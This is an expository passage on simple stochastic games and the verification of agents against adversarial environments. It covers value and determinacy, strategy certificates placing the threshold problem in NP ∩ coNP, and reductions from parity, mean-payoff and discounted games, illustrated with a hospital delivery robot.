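# Simple stochastic games and the verification of agents against adversarial environments

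## An agent, an environment that may be hostile, and chance

A simple stochastic game is a mathematical model of a contest between two players in which some moves are random. The players move a token around a finite graph, a set of points (vertices) connected by arrows. One player, the agent, tries to bring the token to a goal, and the other, the environment, tries to keep it away. At certain vertices, the token moves at random. The value of the game is the greatest probability of success that the agent can guarantee whatever the environment does. Many questions about the reliability of a robot or a piece of software can be answered by computing such a value, but nobody yet knows how fast a computer can do this in the worst case.

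### From Markov chains to games

The simplest related model is the Markov chain, which has a finite set of states, fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next, and no players making choices. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The probability of ever reaching a goal from each state is the solution to a system of linear equations. This probability is 1 at the goal, 0 at states with no path to the goal, and at every other state the average of the probabilities at the next states, weighted by the chance of moving to each.

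A Markov decision process (MDP) adds one player, who picks the next move in some states and wants to reach the goal with the highest possible probability. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) shows how to find the best choices in polynomial time with linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The environment in an MDP may be unreliable, but its probabilities stay the same whether or not they hurt the player.

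A simple stochastic game is played on a finite directed graph whose vertices are divided among the agent, its opponent the environment, and chance, with two additional sinks, one for success and one for failure. Each chance vertex has a probability distribution over its successors. At every step, a token moves along an arrow out of its current vertex. The player who owns the vertex chooses the arrow, or it is drawn at random if the vertex belongs to chance. The agent wins if the token reaches the success sink. If the token never reaches either sink, the agent has failed, and Zielonka (2018), in *Simple Stochastic Games*, expresses this convention by giving such a play a payoff of 0. The literature usually calls the agent Max and the environment Min, because the agent tries to maximize the probability of success and the environment tries to minimize it. Both players see the token and remember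 every past move; an agent that sees only part of the state faces a much harder problem.

The original definition, in Anne Condon's *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992), is stricter because chance must move the token to each neighbour with equal probability. Many later authors also require exactly two arrows out of each vertex. These restrictions lose no generality. For instance, two fair coin flips can replace a lottery that succeeds with probability 3/4, if heads on either flip wins. Bertrand and colleagues convert any game with rational probabilities into the fair-coin form in polynomial time without changing the value of any original vertex.

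### Strategies and a small example

A strategy is a rule that says what a player does after each possible history of play, and it may use randomness. A positional strategy makes one fixed choice at each vertex, without memory or randomness. Srivathsan points out in *Simple Stochastic Games* that once both players have fixed positional strategies, the game becomes a Markov chain. If only one player has fixed a positional strategy, the other faces an MDP, and an optimal strategy in that MDP is a best response.

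Take a game with one agent vertex, *a*, and one environment vertex, *e*. At *a* the agent can take a gamble that succeeds with probability 1/2, or it can move to *e*. At *e* the environment can send play back to *a*, or on to a better gamble that succeeds with probability 3/4. Both gambles end the game. Each player has two positional strategies, so there are four Markov chains to work out. Starting from *a*, the probabilities of success are:

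| | Environment sends play back to *a* | Environment sends play to the 3/4 gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the 1/2 gamble | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent moves to *e* | 0 | 3/4 |

The 0 comes from the convention about endless play. If the agent always moves to *e* to try for the better gamble, the environment can always send the token back to *a*, and play never ends. Taking the 1/2 gamble guarantees the agent a 1/2 chance of success. The agent cannot guarantee more, because if the environment always returns the token, the 1/2 gamble is the only way to succeed. The value at *a* is therefore 1/2. The value at *e* is also 1/2, because the environment does best to send the token back to *a*, where the agent then takes the 1/2 gamble.

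Memory does not raise this guarantee, but it can still be useful. Suppose the agent tries *e* once and takes the 1/2 gamble if play comes back. This strategy also guarantees 1/2, and it earns 3/4 against an environment that happens to be obliging. Strategies with the same worst case can therefore perform quite differently against other environments.

### Value, and why the order of commitment does not matter

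Write $P_v(\sigma,\tau)$ for the probability of reaching the goal from vertex $v$ when the agent plays strategy $\sigma$ and the environment plays $\tau$. If the agent has to commit first, and the environment picks its reply in full knowledge of $\sigma$, the agent can secure

$$\sup_\sigma \inf_\tau P_v(\sigma,\tau).$$

("Sup" and "inf" are the maximum and minimum, or the limits that the players can approach if no strategy attains them.) If the environment commits first, the corresponding number is $\inf_\tau \sup_\sigma P_v(\sigma,\tau)$. The second number is never smaller than the first, since the agent can now choose its strategy knowing the environment's. The gap is as wide as possible in rock-paper-scissors with announced moves, because whoever announces first loses.

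In a simple stochastic game, the two numbers are equal at every vertex. Game theorists call this property determinacy, and the common number is the value. Bertrand and colleagues give a short proof, sketched here. Let $u_k(v)$ be the best probability of success that the agent can guarantee within $k$ moves. In a game of limited length, it doesn't matter who commits first, because one can work backwards from the last move, taking the largest of the successors' probabilities at the agent's vertices, the smallest at the environment's, and the average at chance vertices. As $k$ grows, $u_k(v)$ never falls, so it approaches a limit $u(v)$. The agent can guarantee a probability as close to $u(v)$ as it likes by choosing a large enough $k$ and playing the best strategy for $k$ moves.

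The environment can keep the agent's probability of reaching the goal from $v$ at or below $u(v)$ by always moving to a successor where $u$ is smallest. The expected value of $u$ at the token's position then starts at $u(v)$ and never rises, because the agent's moves cannot increase $u$, the environment's moves leave it unchanged, and the lotteries leave it unchanged on average. Since $u$ is 1 at the goal and never negative, the probability of having reached the goal cannot exceed this expectation. The agent can guarantee a probability arbitrarily close to $u(v)$, but none higher than $u(v)$.

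In the example game, the agent can guarantee 1/2 from *a* once it has two moves (choose the gamble, then let it resolve) and from *e* once it has three. Allowing more moves doesn't change the results of the backward calculation.

The same reasoning yields equations that the values must satisfy. Here they are

$$u(a)=\max\left(\tfrac12,\,u(e)\right),\qquad u(e)=\min\left(u(a),\,\tfrac34\right).$$

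Setting both unknowns to 1/2 solves the equations, but so does setting both to 0.6 or any other number between 1/2 and 3/4, because *a* and *e* form a loop and each can take its value from the other. The true values are always the least solution. Srivathsan proves that the solution is unique in "stopping" games, where play reaches a sink with probability 1 whatever the players do, but this example is not a stopping game.

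Knowing the values is also not enough to play optimally. Both of the agent's moves at *a* lead to a vertex with value 1/2, so an agent that only looks for a successor of highest value might move to *e* every time and end with 0. Bertrand and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that an optimal strategy must also make progress towards the target. In every simple stochastic game, both players have optimal positional strategies, so an agent needs neither memory nor randomness to achieve its best guarantee.

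Determinacy can fail when the agent has several goals. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* proves that it holds when the agent ranks its goals in strict order of importance, and notes that it was already known to fail in some games without such a ranking.

Complexity theorists mostly study the threshold question, the yes-or-no problem of whether the value is at least some given number. (Condon asked whether it exceeds 1/2. In the example it does not, because the value is exactly 1/2.) Little is lost by this change, since the exact value can be recovered from the answers to a few threshold questions. Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2018), in *Solving simple stochastic games with few coin toss positions*, note that in a fair-coin game with $r$ chance vertices every value is a fraction with denominator at most $4^r$. Two different fractions of that kind are more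 than $2^{-4r}$ apart, so halving the range about $4r$ times, with one threshold question each time, leaves only one possible value.

### What it means to treat the environment as an adversary

When a delivery robot crosses a hospital corridor, the agent chooses the robot's moves. A modeller can treat wheel slip and sensor noise as chance, since engineers can measure how often they happen. Nobody has trustworthy probabilities for whether a visitor will stop or step into the robot's path, so the modeller can let the environment choose people's steps without assigning probabilities to them. If the game then has value 0.98, the robot has a strategy that gets it across with probability at least 0.98 against every pattern of movement the graph permits. The guarantee covers people who walk at random, because the environment's strategy can be randomised, and people who conspire against the robot.

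Gimbert and Horn (2008), in *Simple Stochastic Games with Few Random Vertices are Easy to Solve*, describe a software case with the players' labels reversed, which makes no difference to the mathematics. The target is an error state. The software driver is Min and picks actions that make the error less likely, while Max stands for whatever in the driver's environment has no known probabilities. An optimal strategy for Min is a driver that minimises the probability of error however that part of the environment behaves.

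Treating the environment as an adversary covers every possibility at once, even if the environment is not malicious. Křetínský, Ramneantu and Slivinskiy (2022) mention two uses in which no real opponent exists. A game can serve as a simplified version of a very large MDP, or as a cautious version of an MDP whose probabilities are not known precisely.

Worst-case analysis can be very pessimistic. Suppose the environment's choice at *e* is replaced by a lottery that sends play back to *a* with probability 0.999 and on to the 3/4 gamble with probability 0.001. The agent can keep moving to *e* until it gets through, which happens with probability 1, so its chance of success is 3/4. The same holds for any probability of return below 1. The chance falls to 1/2 only if the environment can keep sending play back forever. If the real system behaves like the lottery, an agent that takes the gamble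 recommended by the worst-case analysis loses a third of the attainable success probability.

Modellers can recover some of this by restricting the adversary. If a controller's network is under attack, for instance, it might be reasonable to assume that the attacker can block at most three messages. Each vertex then also records how many blocks remain, and blocking moves disappear when the count reaches zero. In the example, allowing at most three returns from *e* raises the value at *a* to 3/4, because the fourth visit to *e* must lead to the better gamble. The guarantee no longer applies if the attacker can block a fourth message.

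### From Shapley to Condon

All these models derive from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's six-page article *Stochastic Games* (1953). In Shapley's games, two players choose their actions simultaneously, and the pair of actions determines both a payment and the probabilities of the next state. Play also has some chance of stopping at every step. Shapley proved that these games have a value and that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. These strategies may need to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors. Research on the one-player case also goes back to the 1950s, when Richard Bellman worked on it.

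Later authors dropped the assumption that play must stop. In *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966), Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp gave a convergent algorithm for games that never end. Dean Gillette had already studied such games, but one of the proofs contained an error, which Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman corrected in 1969. Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen trace the existence of optimal positional strategies in simple stochastic games to the corrected theorem. In 1998, Ashok Maitra and William Sudderth extended determinacy to a far wider class of objectives.

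Turn-based games became a subject of their own in the 1980s and 1990s, according to *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*. In 1992, Condon simplified them to a graph, a fair coin and two sinks, and asked how hard the simplified game is to solve. Shapley's model was nearly forty years old by then, and many algorithms had been developed for it, but Condon could cite none known to run in polynomial time.

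### How hard is the computation?

Computer scientists measure an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size $n$ of the input, which here is roughly the number of symbols needed to write down the game. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$, bounds the number of steps. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. In exponential time, the bound has $n$ in the exponent, as in $2^n$. Trying every positional strategy takes exponential time, because an agent with two choices at each of 100 vertices has $2^{100}$ such strategies, more than $10^{30}$.

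These games are easy to solve when either the environment or chance is absent. A game with no environment vertices is an MDP, which linear programming solves in polynomial time, and a game with no chance vertices can be solved by a simple backward search from the goal. Games with both are harder, and the difficulty grows with the number of coin tosses. The algorithm of Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen takes time proportional to $r2^r(r\log r+n)$, where $n$ now counts the vertices other than the goal and $r$ the coin tosses among them. It can therefore handle a huge game with ten coin tosses, but is impractical for one with a few hundred.

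A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can verify in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence is hard. It is in coNP if every "no" answer has such evidence. Condon proved that the threshold question is in both classes, where the evidence is a good strategy for one player or the other.

Quasipolynomial time lies between polynomial and exponential. Its bounds have the form $2^{(\log n)^c}$ for a fixed $c$, such as $n^{\log n} = 2^{(\log n)^2}$, with logarithms to base 2. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) solves simple stochastic games exactly within such a bound, with an exponent that grows like $(\log d)^3$ for a problem with $d$ unknowns. Ignoring hidden constants, about $2^{1000}$ steps instead of $2^{1024}$ is hardly an improvement for a game with 1,024 unknowns, but with a million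 unknowns the exponent is about 8,000 instead of a million. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is still open.

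## Why the threshold question lies in NP ∩ coNP

Condon's proof that the threshold question lies in both NP and coNP relies on the fact that checking a strategy in a simple stochastic game is much easier than finding a good one.

### Strategies as evidence

The threshold question is whether the value at a given vertex is at least $q$. Both players have optimal positional strategies, so if the answer is yes, the agent has a positional strategy $\sigma$ that succeeds with probability at least $q$ against every reply. If the answer is no, the environment has a positional strategy $\tau$ that keeps the probability below $q$ whatever the agent does. The two cannot exist in the same game, because playing them against each other would give a probability that is both at least $q$ and below $q$. Each strategy is short to write down because it consists of one arrow for each vertex the player owns.

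Fixing $\sigma$ leaves an MDP, in which linear programming finds a positional best response for the environment in polynomial time. *A Generic Strategy Improvement Method for Simple Stochastic Games* (Auger, Badin de Montjoye and Strozecki, 2021) credits this result to Condon.

Zielonka gives the computation in full. It begins with the set $Z$ of vertices from which the environment can avoid the goal with certainty. Working backwards from the goal, the algorithm marks a chance vertex as soon as it has one marked successor, and an environment vertex only when all its successors have marks. An agent vertex gets a mark when the successor that $\sigma$ picks has one. The vertices that never get a mark form $Z$. The algorithm then gives every vertex a number by solving a linear program:

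$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \textstyle\sum_v x_v\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{\text{goal}}=1,\qquad x_v=0 \ \text{ for } v \text{ in } Z,\\
& x_v\le x_{\sigma(v)} \ \text{ at agent vertices},\\
& x_v\le x_w \ \text{ for every arrow } v\to w \text{ out of an environment vertex},\\
& x_v\le \textstyle\sum_w p(w\mid v)\,x_w \ \text{ at chance vertices}.
\end{aligned}$$

The last three lines apply outside $Z$. If the numbers $x_v$ satisfy the constraints, the expected value of $x$ at the token's position never falls as the token moves, whatever the environment does. With probability 1 the token ends up either at the goal, where $x$ is 1, or in $Z$, where $x$ is 0 and a minimising environment will keep it. So $x_v is at most the probability of success from $v$. The largest numbers that satisfy the constraints are the success probabilities against a best response.

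Verifying an environment strategy $\tau$ is simpler and needs no set $Z$. The program now minimises the sum of non-negative numbers, with the inequalities reversed and the free choice on the agent's side. Linear programming has had polynomial-time algorithms since Leonid Khachiyan's work in 1979, but the number of steps they take grows with the length of the numbers in the input. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI removed that dependence in November 2026.

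In the example game, the agent can prove that the value is at least 1/2 by submitting the strategy that takes the gamble at *a*. This strategy gives the constraints $x_a\le\tfrac12$, $x_e\le x_a$ and $x_e\le\tfrac34$, whose largest solution is $x_a=x_e=\tfrac12$. The environment can refute the claim that the value is at least 3/5 by submitting the strategy that sends play back to *a*, which holds the agent to 1/2.

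If the agent instead submits "always move to *e*", the inequalities alone would allow 3/4 at both vertices. The marking stage prevents this mistake. Vertex *a* can be marked only after *e*, and *e* only after *a*, so neither is ever marked. Both therefore belong to $Z$, and the program correctly returns 0.

Condon asked whether the value exceeds 1/2, which changes the argument little. Because the inequality is strict, the agent's strategy must guarantee more than the threshold, and the environment's must hold the agent to the threshold or below. Fixing the threshold at 1/2 also loses no generality. To handle a threshold of 3/5, we can add a new starting vertex that leads into the original game with probability 5/6 and to the failure sink with probability 1/6. The new value is 5/6 of the old one, so it reaches 1/2 exactly when the old one reaches 3/5.

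### The value equations and their false solutions

A list of numbers, one for each vertex, might seem a more natural certificate than a strategy. The true values satisfy

$$x_v=\begin{cases}
1 & \text{at the goal}\\
0 & \text{at the failure sink}\\
\max_{v\to w} x_w & \text{at agent vertices}\\
\min_{v\to w} x_w & \text{at environment vertices}\\
\sum_w p(w\mid v)\,x_w & \text{at chance vertices.}
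\end{cases}$$

A computer can check these equations in one pass, but false values can satisfy them too. In the example game, $x_a$ and $x_e$ satisfy them exactly when they are equal and lie between 1/2 and 3/4, inclusive. The equation at *e* implies $x_e \le 3/4$, so the equation at *a* implies $x_a \le 3/4$. The minimum at *e* is therefore $x_a$, so $x_e = x_a$, and the equation at *a* implies that both are at least 1/2.

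The loop between *a* and *e* sustains the false values. It is an end component, a set of vertices in which play can stay for ever if the players choose. *Value iteration for simple stochastic games* (Eisentraut, Kelmendi and colleagues, 2022) traces the gap between the least and the greatest solution to end components.

The determinacy proof also shows why the true values are the least solution. It used $u_k(v)$, the best probability of success that the agent can guarantee from $v$ within $k$ moves. Since $u_0$ is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, it cannot exceed any non-negative solution $x$. Taking maxima, minima and averages preserves the order, so $u_k \le x$ for every $k$, and the same bound holds for the limit, which is the value. *Fixpoint Theory* (2021) works with this least solution directly, and notes that many authors avoid the problem by considering only stopping games.

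Adding strategies to the list of numbers does not automatically help. Suppose the agent always moves to *e* and the environment always sends play on to the 3/4 gamble. The agent then succeeds with probability 3/4 from both vertices, and those probabilities satisfy every equation, although the environment is playing badly. Auger and colleagues add a condition on zeros to the equations, but this pair of strategies still passes their test for an optimal pair. That test requires a 0 only at vertices whose value in the whole game is 0, and neither *a* nor *e* is one. The pair fails their test for a best response, which requires a 0 wherever the environment can reduce the success probability of the agent's chosen strategy to 0, which it can do here at both vertices.

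### Forcing the game to end

Another way to remove the false solutions is to send the token to the failure sink with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ before each move. Every play then reaches a sink with probability 1, and the right-hand side of each equation gains a factor of $1-\varepsilon$. Suppose the new equations have two solutions, and let $D$ be the largest difference between them at any vertex. Taking maxima, minima or averages cannot increase this difference, and the new factor shrinks it, so $D\le(1-\varepsilon)D$, which means $D=0$ and the two solutions are the same.

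Srivathsan's uniqueness proof also covers stopping games without such a lottery. If two solutions differ, each vertex where they differ most has a successor with the same difference, and at a chance vertex all successors have it. The players can therefore keep the token among these vertices forever. None of these vertices is a sink, because the solutions agree at the sinks, so play would never stop, which contradicts the assumption that the game stops.

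In the example, putting the lottery on every arrow out of *a* and *e* gives

$$x_a=(1-\varepsilon)\max(\tfrac12,x_e),\qquad x_e=(1-\varepsilon)\min(x_a,\tfrac34).$$

The only solution is $x_a=(1-\varepsilon)/2$ and $x_e=(1-\varepsilon)^2/2$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ these are 0.495 and about 0.490. A value such as 3/5 is no longer a solution, because each trip around the loop reduces it by about two per cent.

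We can also use the modified game to show that the agent has an optimal positional strategy in the original. Because play in the modified game is sure to end, the agent plays optimally by always choosing a successor with the highest value. This strategy is positional, and there are only finitely many positional strategies, so one of them, $\sigma$, must be optimal for arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$. If the agent can guarantee a value $p$ within $k$ moves of the original game, it can guarantee at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k p$ in the modified game, so the modified values approach the original ones as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The diversions can only hurt the agent, so $\sigma$ guarantees at least as much in the original game as in each modified one. It therefore guarantees the original value.

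The probability $\varepsilon$ has to be small enough not to change the answer. For a game with $n$ vertices, *The Complexity of Simple Stochastic Games* (2007) uses $\varepsilon=2^{-9n}$. The modified value is then no higher than the original, and lower by at most half the smallest possible gap between two values. So if the original value is above a threshold that is itself a possible value, the modified value is too.

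The construction adds $9n$ vertices for each arrow to build such a small probability out of fair coins, so a game with 100 vertices and 200 arrows grows to 180,100 vertices. This growth is polynomial, which is enough for a proof, but it makes the construction unattractive in practice. Eisentraut and colleagues point out that $\varepsilon$ falls below standard machine precision in a game with only 27 states.

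### Exact values and unique certificates

Linear algebra gives the bound of $4^r$ on the denominators of the values in a fair-coin game with $r$ chance vertices. Suppose both players fix positional strategies. We set the value to 0 at every vertex that cannot reach the goal, and skip over the remaining player vertices because each now has only one possible next move. Each remaining chance vertex gives an equation of the form $2x=y+z$. By Cramer's rule, each value is a ratio of two determinants with integer entries. The absolute values of the coefficients in each row add up to at most 4, so the determinant in the denominator is at most $4^r$.

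Different values therefore lie at least $1/16^r$ apart, so an approximation with an error below half that distance leaves only one candidate, which the continued-fraction method finds quickly. The example game needs three fair coins, one for the 1/2 gamble and two for the 3/4 gamble, so its denominators are at most 64 and its gaps at least 1/4,096. If a solver returns 0.5001 with an error below 1/8,192, the exact value must be 1/2. For a game with 100 coins, the solver must produce about 121 correct decimal places.

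The bounds also sharpen Condon's theorem from NP ∩ coNP to UP ∩ coUP. UP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has exactly one certificate that the verifier accepts, and coUP is the same for "no". The list of a stopping game's values can serve as the certificate because each game has only one such list. Strategies don't fit the definition, since an agent with two equally good gambles could submit a strategy that uses either.

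*A reduction from parity games to simple stochastic games* (Chatterjee and Fijalkow, 2011) therefore uses that list of vertex values as the certificate. The verifier checks the equations and compares the value at the starting vertex with the threshold. In a fair-coin game with $n$ vertices, the numerators and denominators are at most $4^{n-1}$, so the list takes on the order of $n^2$ bits. The same list certifies either answer, so the threshold question is in UP ∩ coUP.

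A strategy is far more convenient than the list for an actual check. For a game with 100 vertices and 200 arrows, the bound on the list's size after the stopping transformation is about 16 gigabytes, while a strategy for either player has at most 100 entries.

### What this implies about difficulty

A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time without changing the yes-or-no answer. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. A satisfying assignment is short evidence for a "yes", but nobody knows a kind of evidence for a "no" that is always short.

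If the threshold question were NP-complete, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. The formula would translate into a game whose value is below the threshold, and the environment's strategy in that game would be the proof. The same argument would apply to every problem in NP, so NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, so they do not expect the threshold question to be NP-complete. The quasipolynomial algorithm of Soleymani and Farina gives a second reason to doubt that the question is NP-complete, because every problem in NP would then have a quasipolynomial algorithm.

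Computing the value itself is a search problem with a similar status. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) notes that it belongs to both PLS and PPAD, two classes of problems that always have a solution. In PLS, a local search that keeps making improvements must eventually find one. In PPAD, which includes computing approximate fixed points, following a path through a very large graph is guaranteed to lead to one.

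None of this provides a fast algorithm. Condon's proof shows how to check a given strategy, but the obvious way to find one is still to try exponentially many. Nor does it rule out a fast algorithm. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026) compares the present state of stochastic games with that of linear programming in the 1970s. Duality gave linear programs short certificates for both answers well before Khachiyan found a polynomial-time algorithm.

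Since the threshold question is in NP, a proof that no such algorithm exists for stochastic games would also show that P and NP are different. Whether they are different was still an open problem in November 2026, when *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) listed it among those that AI had not solved.

### Checking a guarantee without being able to find it

Suppose a company promises a hospital that its delivery robot will cross a corridor with probability at least 0.98, however people move. The company gives an auditor a table with one move for each agent vertex. The auditor, who has the game graph, can check the table by solving one linear program, without searching for a strategy or trusting the company's software. If a bug in the company's solver produces a table that doesn't guarantee 0.98, the table fails the check. The strategy doesn't have to be optimal. If the value of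 the game is 0.99, a table that guarantees 0.981 still proves the promise.

A failed check rules out the submitted strategy, but another strategy may still meet the promise. Suppose that in the example game the company promises 1/2 and submits "always move to *e*". The auditor computes that this strategy guarantees 0 and can show the company the attack that reduces it to 0. The promise is still sound, because taking the gamble would fulfil it.

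To show that a promise is impossible, the auditor needs a strategy for the environment, like "send play back" against a promise of 3/5. Given such a strategy, reprogramming the robot cannot help, so the company has to lower the promise or change the game, for instance by closing a door so that visitors have fewer moves. If neither side can find a certificate, the question stays undecided, even though a certificate must exist for one side.

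Whoever supplies the strategy can also supply the numbers $x_v$, so the auditor only has to check each inequality once. This is enough for an environment strategy, but for an agent strategy the auditor must also do the backward marking. Otherwise, the auditor would accept the false value 3/4 from the example.

All this is fast relative to the number of vertices, but that number may be enormous. With 100 positions in the corridor, one robot and ten visitors, the graph can have $100^{11}=10^{22}$ vertices, and no auditor could even read a table with an entry for each situation the robot might face. A strategy with memory is even harder to verify, because the auditor must check every vertex in combination with every memory state.

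## How parity, mean-payoff and discounted games reduce to simple stochastic games

A simple stochastic game suits an agent that has to reach a goal, but many agents have no final goal. For example, a hospital robot that fetches medicine on request should keep answering requests for as long as it runs. Computer scientists describe such endless tasks with parity games, mean-payoff games and discounted games. All three can be translated into simple stochastic games in polynomial time, so an algorithm that solves simple stochastic games can also be used for endless tasks.

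### Three ways to judge endless play

The basic versions of parity, mean-payoff and discounted games have no sinks and no chance vertices. The agent and the environment move a token around a finite graph forever, and the games differ only in how they score the infinite path.

A parity game gives every vertex a whole number called its priority, and the agent wins if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. This rule can express requirements such as "every request is eventually answered", which can be written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time. Chatterjee and Fijalkow note that parity objectives cover every ω-regular condition, the standard class of conditions on infinite runs. The graph may first need extra vertices to record relevant facts about the run so far.

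In a mean-payoff game, every arrow has a whole-number weight, and the agent tries to maximise the long-run average weight per move. Zwick and Paterson (1996), in *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs*, apply these games to a system that serves an endless stream of requests. Serving a request carries a larger penalty in some states than in others, and changing state carries a penalty too. If an adversary picks the requests, solving the game gives the lowest average penalty per request that the system can guarantee. A finite stretch of play doesn't affect the long-run average, so an agent can perform badly for a million moves without lowering its score.

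A discounted game also has weights, but a reward counts for less the later it comes. If $w_i$ is the weight of move $i$, counting from 0, the agent receives

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\lambda^i w_i,\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

With a discount factor $\lambda$ of 0.99, a reward 100 moves away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Multiplying the discounted sum by $1-\lambda$ makes a steady reward of 3 per move worth exactly 3.

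Both players have optimal positional strategies in all three games. Once they fix these strategies, the token follows a path to some cycle and goes round it forever. The lowest priority on that cycle decides the outcome of a parity game, and the cycle's average weight decides the outcome of a mean-payoff game.

### From priorities to weights

A parity game with three vertices can describe the robot's job. At *idle* (priority 2), the environment either leaves the robot idle or sends a request, which moves the token to *pending*. At *pending* (priority 1), the agent either waits, which keeps the token there, or serves the request, which moves it to *served* (priority 0). From *served*, the token always returns to *idle*. The agent loses only if it leaves a request pending forever, because then 1 is the only priority that recurs.

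The translation into a mean-payoff game, which Chatterjee and Fijalkow credit to Marcin Jurdziński, replaces priorities with powers of the number of vertices. If the game has $n$ vertices and priorities $0,\dots,d-1$, every arrow out of a vertex $v$ with priority $p(v)$ can have the weight

$$w(v)=(-1)^{p(v)}\,n^{\,d-p(v)}.$$

For the robot, $n=d=3$, so the weights are 27 at *served*, −9 at *pending* and 3 at *idle*. The total weight of a cycle has the same sign as the weight of its lowest priority. If that priority is $p$, at least one vertex contributes a weight of size $n^{d-p}$. There are at most $n-1$ other vertices, and each contributes at most $n^{d-p-1}$ with the opposite sign. The agent therefore wins the parity game exactly when it can guarantee a positive average weight.

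If the environment keeps sending requests and the agent keeps serving them, the average payoff is $(3-9+27)/3=7$. The average is 3 if the environment leaves the robot idle and −9 if the agent waits forever at *pending*. The agent should serve every request, and the environment's best reply is to send none, so the mean payoff is 3 from every vertex.

### From averages to a chance of stopping

Discounting hardly changes the value of a mean-payoff game if $\lambda$ is close enough to 1. The path to the final cycle has fewer than $n$ moves, and together they carry at most $n(1-\lambda)$ of the total weight in the discounted sum. The discount also has little effect within one trip round the cycle. Zwick and Paterson prove that the discounted value $v(\lambda)$ and the mean payoff $v$ satisfy

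$$|v(\lambda)-v|\le 2n(1-\lambda)W,$$

where $W$ is the largest absolute weight. They choose $\lambda=1-1/(4n^3W)$, which makes the error at most $1/(2n^2)$. The mean payoff is a fraction with a denominator of at most $n$, because it is the average over a cycle. Two different fractions of this kind are at least $1/(n(n-1))$ apart, so rounding recovers the exact value. For the robot, $\lambda=1-1/2916$ and the error is at most 1/18.

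A simple stochastic game has no discount, but it can stop at random. Zwick and Paterson first rescale the weights to lie between 0 and 1, which here means replacing $w$ with $w'=(w+27)/54$. They then put a chance vertex on every arrow. With probability $\lambda$ play continues along the arrow, with probability $(1-\lambda)w'$ it goes to the success sink, and with the remaining probability $(1-\lambda)(1-w')$ to the failure sink. The agent's value equation becomes

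$$x_v=\max_{v\to u}\bigl((1-\lambda)w'_v+\lambda x_u\bigr),$$

which is also the equation for the rescaled discounted game. The environment's equation is the same with a minimum. Play is sure to stop, so the equations have only one solution and the two games have equal values.

| Vertex | Priority | Weight | Discounted value | Chance of success if play stops here | Value in the simple stochastic game |
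|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *served* | 0 | 27 | 3.0082 | 1 | 0.55571 |
| *pending* | 1 | −9 | 3.0041 | 1/3 | 0.55563 |
| *idle* | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5/9 | 0.55556 |

A mean payoff of 0 corresponds to a success probability of 1/2, so the agent wins the parity game from a vertex exactly when that vertex's value in the final game is above 1/2. The final game has eight vertices besides the sinks, because each of the five arrows has gained a chance vertex. The players' own vertices and choices have not changed, so a table of the robot's choices in the simple stochastic game also works in the parity game.

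Play in the robot's game lasts 2,916 moves on average. In a game with 100 vertices and ten priorities, it lasts $4\times10^{26}$ moves on average, the largest weight is $10^{20}$, and a winning vertex can have a value only about $5\times10^{-21}$ above 1/2. The reduction still takes polynomial time because these numbers have fewer than 30 digits, but an algorithm that follows play move by move could not finish in practice.

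### A direct route for parity games

Chatterjee and Fijalkow skip the two intermediate games and use much larger stopping probabilities. They renumber the priorities to make each vertex's priority distinct, keeping their order and parity and starting at 4 or 5. Whenever the token is about to enter a vertex with new priority $j$, play stops with probability $2^{-j}$, in success if $j$ is even and in failure if $j$ is odd.

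These probabilities add up to at most 1/8, so play reaches its final cycle with probability at least 7/8. Suppose the lowest priority on that cycle is even and leads to success with probability $P$ per trip. The odd priorities on the cycle are all higher, and their stopping probabilities add up to at most $P(\tfrac12+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{32}+\cdots)=\tfrac23P$. So once play is on the cycle, the agent succeeds with probability at least $1/(1+\tfrac23)=3/5$. Its overall chance of success is at least $\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac35=\tfrac{21}{40}$. By the same argument, that chance is at most 19/40 if the environment wins the parity game.

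In the robot's game, the new priorities are 4, 5 and 6, and the stopping probabilities are 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64. If the agent always serves, it now succeeds with certainty against an environment that leaves the robot idle. The environment does better by continuing to send requests, which lowers the agent's chance of success from *idle* to 2449/3473, or about 0.705. The three-step route gave 0.556, with the opposite best response for the environment. Only the comparison with 1/2 carries over to the parity game. Both values are above 1/2, so the agent wins the parity game, and it does so with certainty rather than with either of these probabilities.

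For a parity game with $m$ arrows, the direct route produces a game of size $O(m\log n)$ if we store each probability as its exponent $j$. The three-step route can produce one of size $O(mn\log n)$.

### When the original game already contains chance

A stochastic parity game has chance vertices as well as priorities, and its value is the highest probability with which the agent can guarantee the parity condition. Chatterjee and Fijalkow expected their direct reduction from parity games to extend to these games but could not prove it. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025), in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, prove that it does.

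The reduction from parity games uses a gadget that replaces each vertex $v$ with two copies. Every arrow into $v$ now leads to the first copy, a chance vertex where play stops with a small probability $\alpha_{p(v)}$, in success if the priority $p(v)$ is even and in failure if it is odd. Otherwise the token moves to the second copy, where the owner of $v$ chooses the next move or, if $v$ was a chance vertex, the original lottery takes place.

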